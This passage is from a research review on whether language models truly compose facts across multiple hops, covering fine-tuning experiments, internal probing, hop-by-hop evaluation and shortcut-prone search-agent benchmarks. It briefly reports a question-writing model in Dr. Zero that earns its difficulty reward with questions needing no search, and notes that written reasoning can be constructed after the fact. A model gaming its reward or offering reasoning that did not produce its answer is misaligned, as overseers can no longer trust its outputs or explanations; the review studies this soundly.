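One possible explanation was that the models had stored the facts in the wrong order. A transformer can look up Hay's birthplace only after it has found Hay, so the second fact has to be in a later layer than the first. If that were the only problem, accuracy should have been around 50%, because about half of the chains would have been in the right order by luck. Balesni and colleagues still tested this by training the first facts into Llama's early layers and the second facts into later ones. Accuracy stayed near chance. Training the model to represent the bridge entity internally didn't help either, because what it learned about the training chains didn't carry over to new ones.

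The result changed when only the first fact was invented. Llama learned that a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, has Scala as her favorite programming language. It had learned that Martin Odersky created Scala in its original training. Across 17 small datasets of this kind, it correctly answered more than 99% of the first hops, about 65% of the second hops and about 20% of the two-hop questions. If all its correct two-hop answers came from cases where it could answer both hops separately, it combined the two facts in about 31% of those cases (0.20 / 0.65). Balesni and colleagues regard this as definitive evidence of latent two-hop reasoning, because no earlier text could have linked Odersky to a person who doesn't exist.

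Models also had some success when two invented facts appeared in the same training document or in the same prompt. When both facts are in the prompt, the model doesn't need to recall them. Success with a shared training document is ambiguous, because a model that repeatedly sees Russ and Showing together can learn to associate them directly.

A model may store facts added by fine-tuning differently from those it learned in its initial training. Karmim and colleagues avoided this complication by training small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. They divided the people into two groups. Both groups had ordinary biographies, but only the first also appeared in two-hop facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend. The researchers then trained the models to answer questions about some of the first group, and tested them on the rest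 of that group and on the second group.

| Extra pretraining text about the first group | Two-hop accuracy, first group (%) | Two-hop accuracy, second group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single facts only | 1 | 1 |
| Two-hop facts that name the friend or enemy | 2 | 2 |
| Two-hop facts that don't name the friend or enemy | 54 | 1 |
| Both kinds, as sentences and as database triples | 76 | 1 |

In the first row, the models correctly answered 97% of single-hop questions about both groups, so they had learned the facts. No version of the extra text helped with the second group or with three-hop questions about either group.

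The 76% is less impressive than it looks because the pretraining text had already given two-hop facts about people in the first group, so a correct answer may simply repeat one of them. Karmim and colleagues similarly suggest that the models learned associations for particular people instead of a general way to combine facts. They also conclude that a model needs to see facts combined during pretraining before it can combine them itself. But it can't need to see every person in a two-hop context, because Llama had never seen Nadia Hassan-Virtanen in one.

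### Why the second hop fails

The difference may be that Llama's second fact was already familiar. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested each hop separately, using 40,000 single facts about made-up entities. A small eight-layer transformer learned all of these facts and also trained on 273,600 two-hop questions, which used only 95% of them. The model therefore knew the remaining 5% but had never practiced combining them with other facts.

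The researchers trained one model in the standard way and another with a loop, in which the top four layers were the same as the bottom four:

| Practiced in two-hop questions | Standard model | Looped model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both facts | reached 100% | 100 |
| Second fact only | improved late in training | 97 |
| First fact only | near chance | 97 |
| Neither fact | near chance | 84 |

The standard model could use a new first fact but not a new second one. Both of Balesni and colleagues' results fit this pattern. In the Scala experiment, the first fact was new, but the second could have appeared in many contexts in Llama's training data. In the experiment with Russ and Hay, neither test fact had appeared in a two-hop question, and the models failed. If this explanation is right, models should also fail when a familiar first fact is followed by an invented second one, which would be a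 good test.

Zhang and colleagues found a likely cause inside the model. For a two-hop question, the model had identified the bridge entity by layer 5 and used the later layers to find the answer. For a single fact, it had already found the answer by layer 5, so the later layers only had to convert it into an output. When the model learns the single fact "Hay was born in Showing", for example, its early layers learn to get from the written name "Hay" to "Showing", but its later layers don't. If a question refers to Hay only as Russ's spouse, the model identifies Hay too late to use the early layers that link Hay to Showing.

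Two changes supported this explanation. Training the later layers further on the unpracticed facts, with internal states instead of words as input, substantially improved accuracy without any new two-hop questions. The loop had a similar effect because it lets the model apply its early layers to the bridge entity. The cosine similarity between the bridge entity's internal state at layer 5 and the state its written name produced at layer 1 was −0.003 in the standard model and 0.81 in the looped model, where 0 means no similarity and 1 means the same direction.

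The loop also helped on natural-language questions built from Wikidata, though less. When neither fact had been practiced, a looped GPT-style model scored 66% and a looped Llama-style model scored 62%. These are small models trained for the purpose, so a large model may not improve by the same amount.

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on chains of two, three and four hops. The number of layers the models needed grew in proportion to the number of hops, while the amount of training data they needed grew exponentially. These results are consistent with models failing suddenly as chains get longer, even when they know every fact.

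### Associations that training builds from two facts

A model can also answer a new two-hop question through an association that no document ever stated. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, produced this effect by training models on single facts and also training them to repeat each bridge entity, so that the input "Hay" had to produce the output "Hay". Models trained without this small addition, which they call an identity bridge, failed on two-hop questions. Adding it let several types of transformer answer almost all of them when there was only one kind of first hop, although training had included no two-hop questions.

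To explain why, Lin and colleagues analyzed a very simple model that gives every input word a score for every possible output and adds the scores up. With the earlier example, the score for "Showing" would be:

score(Showing) = W(Russ, Showing) + W(spouse, Showing) + W(birth city, Showing)

W(x, y) is how strongly the input x favors the output y. "Birth city" favors all cities about equally, and "spouse" favors people. The choice between cities therefore depends on which one "Russ" favors. The model never computes that Russ's spouse is Hay, so it can answer correctly only if training has linked Russ directly to Showing.

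The identity bridge creates this link because training favors, among the solutions that fit the data, those in which different inputs share the same patterns (formally, those where the matrix W has a small nuclear norm). Given the input "Hay", the model has to favor both "Hay", because of the identity bridge, and "Showing", because of the second fact. Given "Russ", it has to favor "Hay". The simplest solution treats "Hay" and "Showing" as outputs that go together, so the model comes to favor "Showing" for "Russ" as well. Without the identity bridge, nothing in training connects the output "Hay" to the output "Showing". Lin and colleagues proved that, for a large dataset with one kind of first hop, the simple model answers every two-hop question correctly with the identity bridge and gets every one wrong without it.

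This shortcut can fail when the training data links a person to more than one other person. If Russ also has a boss, who was born in a different city from his spouse, "Russ" raises the scores of both cities, while "spouse" adds the same scores whoever the question is about. The simple model therefore can't match the right city to the right relation for everyone. As Lin and colleagues raised the number of first-hop relations from one to nine, accuracy fell for the simple model, GPT-2 and three more modern designs. They conclude that standard transformers also tend to use the shortcut. Similar accuracy doesn't prove a similar method, but the scores that GPT-2 gave to individual inputs had the same pattern as the simple model's.

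Stronger regularization, which discourages needlessly complicated fits to the data, restored much of GPT-2's accuracy on the harder data. The internal state for "Russ, spouse" also moved closer to the state for "Hay", which looks more like finding the bridge entity first.

Lin and colleagues found signs of the shortcut in large pretrained models too. They fine-tuned the models on single facts, then gave them prompts that left out the first relation, such as a novel's title followed by "was born in the city of". When fine-tuning enabled a model to answer the two-hop question, it also made the same city more likely after the shortened prompt. The researchers interpret this as a direct link from the novel to the city. But since a novel can't have a birthplace, a model could also have treated the title as a reference to the author and performed both hops.

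These results weaken the claim that the Scala experiment rules out shortcuts. Each of its 17 datasets gave the fictional people only one kind of first fact, the condition where a direct association works best. Learning that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen likes Scala may have made the model associate her with everything connected to Scala, including Martin Odersky. If so, the model combined the two facts during fine-tuning, not when it read the question. Giving each person a favorite language and a most hated one would help separate the two explanations.

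SOCRATES has the same limitation, because its filter looks for entities that occur together, and these associations can exist between entities that don't. They might explain some of GPT-4o's success with countries, since a person strongly associated with France may also be weakly associated with everything French. The chains through numbers are harder to explain this way, because the model has to turn 47 into 1947 before it can find Gide, and it did better when it had more tokens to process.

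### Finding the bridge entity inside a model

A model may work through the hops internally even when it writes no steps, so researchers look for the bridge entity in its internal states. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They first tested whether mentioning the song increased the model's internal recall of Wonder, compared with mentioning something unrelated to him. They then tested whether stronger recall of Wonder made the model use what it knew about his mother. They found substantial evidence for the first hop but only moderate evidence for the second.

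Other work suggests that the second hop is weaker. Balesni and colleagues describe research by Biran and colleagues in which models often identified the bridge entity internally, but their later layers didn't use it. On SOCRATES, models formed a representation of the bridge entity more often for the kinds of question where they combined facts better.

A model may represent the bridge entity internally without using it to produce the answer. When asked for the mother of the singer of "Superstition", it might represent Stevie Wonder because the prompt mentions his song, but get his mother's name from a direct association with the song title. To test whether the answer depends on the bridge entity, researchers have to change the model's internal state and see what happens to the answer.

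Zhang and colleagues took the state that represented the bridge entity in their small transformer and replaced it with one from a different fact about the same entity. As training went on, the model gave the right answer more often after this swap, and its accuracy on new two-hop questions rose at the same time. When they replaced the state with random noise, the model failed. The answer therefore depended on the bridge entity, and the model had learned to represent that entity similarly across different facts. This is good evidence of real composition, even though the model wrote down no steps.

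Editing a model's stored facts provides a similar test for larger models. Suppose researchers change Scarlett Johansson's birth year from 1984 to 1988, then ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year she was born. A model that uses her birth year to find the answer should now give South Korea, while one that relies on an association between her name and the United States should still give the United States. The "shortcut neurons" described in the survey by Pan and colleagues were identified from cases where models kept the old answer after an edit.

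However, a failed edit doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut. The model may store her birth year in more than one place, and the edit may have changed the copy it uses for direct questions but not the one it uses inside a longer question. A successful edit is more informative, because an old association with the United States can't produce the answer South Korea.

A single model can use both true two-hop reasoning and shortcuts. Balesni and colleagues report that Lindsey and colleagues found circuits for both when they traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

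## Checking the intermediate steps of reasoning models and search agents

A correct answer is better evidence of multi-step reasoning if the model also got the intermediate steps right. Researchers check those steps by asking each hop as a separate question, by labeling the reasoning that a model writes out, or by recording which pages a search agent opens. They have used each method to find correct answers with a wrong or missing hop. But the steps a model writes may not have produced its answer. A model may also do a hop without writing it down, so a missing hop in the record doesn't prove that the model skipped it.

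### Asking each hop separately

In 2021, Tang, Ng and Tung wrote out the individual hops of 1,000 HotpotQA questions and gave them to models built for multi-hop questions, which did poorly on the single hops. In 2024, Schnitzler, Ho and colleagues ran a similar test on large language models in *MoreHopQA*. They took two-hop questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue and added a step whose result isn't in the passages. For example, "What is the date of birth of the father of Louis XIV?" became a question about the date three weeks later.

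The test's extra step was meant to discourage shortcuts, but a model can still take the original one by finding 27 September 1601 without identifying Louis XIII, then adding three weeks. Asking each model six versions of every question, including the original two-hop question and each of its hops, is more useful than the extra step.

GPT-4 answered all six versions correctly for 38.7% of the 150 questions it received. For another 28.7%, it answered the two-hop question correctly but failed at least one of its hops, which Schnitzler and colleagues call shortcut reasoning. The figures for Llama 3 70B were 33.4% and 19.3%.

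These percentages are out of all questions, not just those answered correctly. GPT-4 answered 110 of the extended questions correctly, and for 58 of those (53%) it also got every other version right. For Llama 3 70B, the share was at least 56%. GPT-4 failed a hop on between 29% and 43% of the original two-hop questions it answered correctly.

Schnitzler and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 relies heavily on shortcuts, but some of the failed hops may be scoring errors. They required an exact match, so a model that answered "Louis XIII of France" instead of "Louis XIII" would fail the first hop despite identifying the right man. The test can also miss shortcuts, because a model may know that Louis XIII was the father of Louis XIV and still answer the full question by picking a likely date.

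### Four-hop questions with an answer for every step

Gu and colleagues provide the correct answer to every hop of their four-hop questions. One question asks which political party in the country of the author of *Candida* was founded a certain number of years before 1968. That number is how many three-member committees can be formed from seven candidates. The answers to the four hops are Bernard Shaw, Ireland, 35 and Fine Gael.

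The question is worded to require four hops, and the last depends on the country. But the four answer options, Fine Gael, the Labour Party, Fianna Fáil and Sinn Féin, are all Irish parties. A model can therefore skip the two hops involving *Candida* and Shaw, work out that the year is 1933, and choose the party founded then.

Gu and colleagues also asked the hops in order without supplying the correct earlier answers, so models had to use their own. When models answered directly, this raised the last-hop error rate by only 4.7 points, to 33.0%.

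That is a small increase for a chain in which every mistake should carry forward. Based on three of the tested models, about 30% to 37% of questions would have a mistake in the first three hops if mistakes were independent. If the model had then had to guess the last hop from four options on each of those questions, last-hop errors would have risen by about 14 to 17 percentage points. Part of the difference could be due to mistakes clustering on the same questions, but the answer options probably also reveal some of the missing information.

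Some evidence also suggests that models use the steps they write. Writing the steps raised accuracy by 21.9 points on questions for which a model could answer all four hops separately, but made almost no difference when it failed three of them. If the steps didn't affect the answers, the gain shouldn't have depended so much on knowing the facts.

### Labeling written reasoning

Asking each hop separately tests whether a model can answer it, but doesn't show how the model answered the full question. In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) therefore labeled the reasoning that six models wrote while answering. They sampled 240 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue and analyzed 1,080 responses. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

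They counted a hop each time a model took evidence from a new document, then compared the number with the intended one. The final scheme has seven categories, illustrated here with the Napoleon question:

| Category | Possible response |
|---|---|
| Right number of hops, all correct | Marie Antoinette, Maria Theresa, Vienna, 1805 |
| Right number, some wrong | Names Maria Theresa but places her death in Prague |
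| Too few, all correct | Goes straight from Marie Antoinette to Vienna and 1805 |
| Too few, some wrong | Names the wrong woman, then gives a year |
| Too many, with extra hops at the end | Completes the chain, then looks up when Napoleon left Vienna |
| Too many, with extra hops earlier | Looks into Louis XVI's family before finding Maria Theresa |
| Misread question | Looks for the year Louis XVI style reached the court |

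An earlier draft of the scheme had a separate category, labeled a shortcut, for responses that reached the right answer through correct hops but too few of them. The final scheme puts every response whose hops are correct but too few in the third category, whether or not the answer is right.

Such shortcuts seem to have been uncommon. Yadav and colleagues report that responses with missing hops were rarely correct on any of the three datasets. The main exception was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which occasionally skipped hops on comparison questions and still answered correctly.

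Extra hops were a much more common fault. On four-hop MuSiQue questions, 45% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's responses had irrelevant hops before or among the required ones, as did 73% of those from the smallest Qwen model. DeepSeek-R1 answered a very high share of MuSiQue questions correctly, but a much smaller share of its responses contained exactly the intended hops. Extra hops, rather than shortcuts, probably explain most of this gap.

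The low rate of skipping is consistent with the deletion tests, which show only that there was another way to reach the answer. A model that reasons at length may still write out every hop when it has all the passages.

Labeling responses by hand is slow, at about four minutes for a complex MuSiQue question, so Yadav and colleagues also tried GPT-4.1-mini as an automatic judge. It agreed with the human labels for 74% to 93% of responses on 2WikiMultihopQA, depending on the model being evaluated. Agreement was lowest on MuSiQue, the dataset with the longest chains, at 47% to 78%.

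### What a written step is evidence of

A response that goes straight from Marie Antoinette to Vienna leaves out a written hop. The model may still have identified Maria Theresa internally, since Yang and colleagues found that models can combine some facts without writing the intermediate step. The category "too few, all correct" therefore includes both responses where the model skipped a hop and responses where it made the hop without writing it down.

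Even a complete chain of reasoning doesn't prove that the model used it to reach the answer. A model could find 1805 by looking for any city that Napoleon occupied, then write a chain that leads to that year. Yadav and colleagues cite causal analyses suggesting that written reasoning is often made up afterwards to justify the answer.

One way to check whether a model's answer depends on a written step is to change that step and let the model continue, much as researchers edit a model's stored facts. If the edited step places Maria Theresa's death in Prague instead of Vienna and the model still answers 1805, the written city may not have determined the answer, or the model may have corrected the error without writing the correction down.

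### Search agents and questions that reveal the route

A search agent is a model that repeatedly issues queries and opens pages before it answers. Its log records when it first retrieved each fact, which a written explanation can't establish. But web search also creates more shortcuts, because a single page may state the final answer.

*Demystifying Deep Search* (2025) argues that the wording of most multi-hop questions also helps the agent too much. Some questions list the hops in order, such as "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?" Others describe the answer through several attributes, such as a former footballer who presents on a certain radio station, so the agent only has to find someone who fits. The paper's benchmark, WebDetective, uses questions without these hints, such as "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?"

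An agent could answer that question with one search on the open web, so WebDetective runs on a modified copy of Wikipedia that hides each entity in the chain until the agent has visited the previous entity's page. The intended route goes from Kane to his brother Chad, then to Chad's stepmother Nicole, and then to her husband, Graham Cornes.

The researchers kept a question only if the language model Qwen3-235B failed it without any evidence, answered it correctly with the whole chain, and failed again whenever they removed one piece. People then checked the remaining questions, leaving 200. As with MuSiQue's filter, a stronger or better-informed model might not need every piece.

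The Kane Cornes example also shows a drawback of removing the hints. His brother's stepmother's husband is probably his father, but the brothers could have different fathers, or the stepmother could have remarried. The agent has to make a plausible inference, whereas the question that listed the relations had a definite answer.

WebDetective scores finding evidence separately from using it. An agent has enough evidence if the pages it visited, together with facts it can recall when asked directly, cover the chain. It also has enough if another model can answer from the visited pages alone. The score for using evidence rewards correct answers based on sufficient evidence and penalizes answers given without it. The benchmark's creators tested 25 models, including these:

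| Model | Had enough evidence (%) | Use of evidence (F1) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.0 | 49.6 | 50.5 |
| Grok-4 | 74.0 | 56.2 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 72.5 | 24.2 | 21.5 |
| o3-Pro | 71.0 | 49.4 | 56.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16.0 | 10.7 | 24.0 |

GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking found enough evidence about equally often, but GPT-5 answered more than twice as many questions correctly. The main difference was in combining the facts, which a single accuracy score would not show.

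The last row is more relevant to shortcuts. GPT-OSS-120B answered 24% of the questions correctly but had enough evidence for only 16%. At least a third of its correct answers therefore came from guessing, recall of the whole answer, or evidence that the scoring missed.

A shorter route can be a legitimate way to answer. One WebDetective question asks which compilation album includes the song "Loneliness of a Middle Distance Runner". The intended route goes through the single on which the song first appeared, but an agent can also find the album in the band's discography. An agent that does so gets full credit.

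It is less clear that WebDetective should reward every short route. Its search score gives extra credit to an agent that searches and then answers correctly in no more hops than the intended route, on the grounds that the agent has used its own knowledge efficiently. But an agent that made a lucky guess after one search would get the same credit.

### Shortcuts in questions written for search agents

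Developers train search agents on large numbers of questions, many of them written by other models. If those questions contain shortcuts, the agent may learn to use them. *Dr. Free* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined Dr. Zero, a method that trains one model to write questions and another to answer them. Dr. Zero rewards the first model for writing difficult questions, judging difficulty by how often the second model answers correctly.

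When Dr. Zero ran with Qwen2.5-3B as its base model, the question writer did no searching for all but one of its 20,201 supposedly multi-hop questions, and 96.4% of the answers were already in the passage it started from. With Qwen3-4B, it did no searching for 85% of its questions, and 84% of the answers were in the starting passage. The labeled number of hops mostly reflected how many the writer had been told to produce.

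Dr. Free builds each question from a chain of linked facts in Wikidata and rewards the writer only if the full chain helps more than any of several shortcuts. A separate model calculates how likely the correct answer is in each case. If ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, the gain is:

g = ℓ(all passages) − max ℓ(shortcut)

The shortcuts are answering with no passages, with only the starting passage, with the results of one search, or with any single passage in the chain. Suppose the answer is a single token with probability 0.8 given the full chain. If its probability is 0.1 under the best shortcut, the gain is ln(0.8/0.1) = ln 8, or about 2.1. If one passage alone also gives 0.8, the gain is zero and the writer gets no reward.

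Qian and colleagues then checked 100 questions from each method, about half with two hops and half with three. The table gives the percentage that a judge model could answer through each shortcut. The middle column uses Wikidata chains but keeps the reward for difficulty:

| What the judge model had | Dr. Zero | Wikidata chains, difficulty reward | Dr. Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 17 | 48 | 5 |
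| Starting passage only | 81 | 20 | 3 |
| Results of one search | 65 | 45 | 2 |
| One part of the chain | 88 | 51 | 5 |

Building questions from a real chain of facts therefore isn't enough, since half of the questions in the middle column still had a one-passage shortcut. Testing for shortcuts directly was much more effective and also seems to have produced better training data. A 3-billion-parameter agent answered 17.2% of MuSiQue questions exactly when trained with Dr. Free, compared with 9.1% when trained with Dr. Zero.

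However, the check covers only the shortcuts that the reward was designed to prevent, and none of them includes two passages from the middle or end of a chain. A three-hop question therefore passes every test if an agent can skip the first hop but needs the passages for the other two. MuSiQue's masking test checks for this kind of shortcut.

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORT-Searcher*, consider a wider range of shortcuts. They define a question's difficulty by its cheapest route, whatever route its writer intended. Let P be any set of clues that is enough to identify the answer. The number of searches needed is then at least:

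min over P of max{M(P), dep(P)}

M(P) is the fewest searches that could supply evidence for all the clues in P, and dep(P) is the length of the longest chain of searches in which each needs a result from the one before. A question with ten clues can still take one search if a single clue identifies the answer and the agent can search for it directly. Deng and colleagues list four causes of cheap routes:

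- One page supports several clues at once.
- One clue fits very few candidates.
- The question contains a name, number or quotation that lets the agent start partway through the chain.
- The model guesses the answer from memory before finding evidence.

To prevent shortcuts, they start from obscure subjects, take facts from different sources, and leave out the names of intermediate entities. They also blur exact values, so that "1863" might become "the second half of the nineteenth century". A strong search agent then tries to answer each draft question, and they revise any that it solves too easily. Among shortcut-prone drafts, revision raised the average number of searches from 28.7 to 55.6. The answer first appeared in the log after 12.1 rounds, up from 5.4.

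Removing the precautions one after another raised the agent's accuracy from 64% to 92% and reduced its searches from 92 to 31 per question. The precautions clearly made the questions harder, but the number of searches isn't the number of hops. Vague clues can require a lot of searching even if no hop depends on another.

A long search doesn't prove that a question needs one. On OpenSeeker, an existing training set, the same agent made about 50 searches per solved question, but the answer had typically appeared by the second or third round. The agent must have used most of the later searches to check the answer or follow other leads.

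In *PhantomEnvironments* (2026), an agent trained on questions with overly specific clues usually pasted the full question into its first search, then reworded it if that failed. A single search is often enough to find the right page when the question contains a rare detail, such as an exact date of birth. An agent trained on plain multi-hop chains split the questions into hops and found the correct answer more often.

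Some benchmark designers now treat the number of hops as something to verify. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) uses the term "declared hop count" because its authors haven't ruled out that fewer documents would be enough. *HopRefusalBench* (2026) has a model count only the hops that the question's wording requires. For questions about images, *VistaHop* (2026) removes one clue at a time and checks whether the remaining evidence still leads to a unique answer. It doesn't treat a model's failure as sufficient proof that a clue is necessary.

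### Searching to confirm a remembered answer

A search log can also look like multi-step research when the agent is only checking a guess. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested this on BrowseComp, a set of difficult questions about facts on the web. Without search tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. When agents could search, more than half of their queries used information that had first appeared in their own reasoning rather than in search results.

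The researchers then let the agents search a collection from which they had removed every document supporting the answer. Average accuracy over six models was 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without searching. They conclude that agents use search mainly to confirm answers they already have. But some of the remaining documents were chosen to be misleading, so an agent that relied on the documents it found could also have abandoned a correct guess. The result shows that many questions could be answered correctly from memory, but it is weaker evidence of how agents behave when the supporting pages are available.

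LiveBrowseComp replaces these questions with 335 that depend on obscure facts from the 90 days before it was built. No model scored above 2% without searching, and scores with search were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp. Both sets took people about as much effort, so much of the drop is probably because models could rely less on memory. Recent facts don't prevent an agent from skipping a hop, but the question writers also made sure that searching for the question itself wouldn't quickly reveal the answer.

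*SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to find unsupported steps in the search logs. It turns each log into a graph, with an arrow from one search to another if a result of the first helped form the second. Facts that appear in neither the question nor any earlier result get an arrow from a node labeled "prior knowledge". A question whose clues depend on each other should produce a long chain of searches, while one with independent clues should produce many searches that lead directly to the answer. A language model draws most of the arrows, and its graphs matched 100 drawn by people fairly well, with an F1 of 86.

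Over 1,350 runs by five agents, a score based on these graphs correctly predicted whether the answer was right 77.6% of the time, compared with 73.8% for a language model that read the full logs. Sang and colleagues also examined 100 runs in which the score and the answer disagreed. In 68, the search looked well organized but the answer was wrong, often because the agent had settled on the wrong person or thing early on. In the other 32, the answer was correct but poorly supported. Some of these agents had relied on unverified memory, but more had run redundant searches that made the graph look disorganized. A disorganized graph is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut. An agent can also answer from memory and still produce an organized graph, because the graph includes only what the agent wrote or retrieved.
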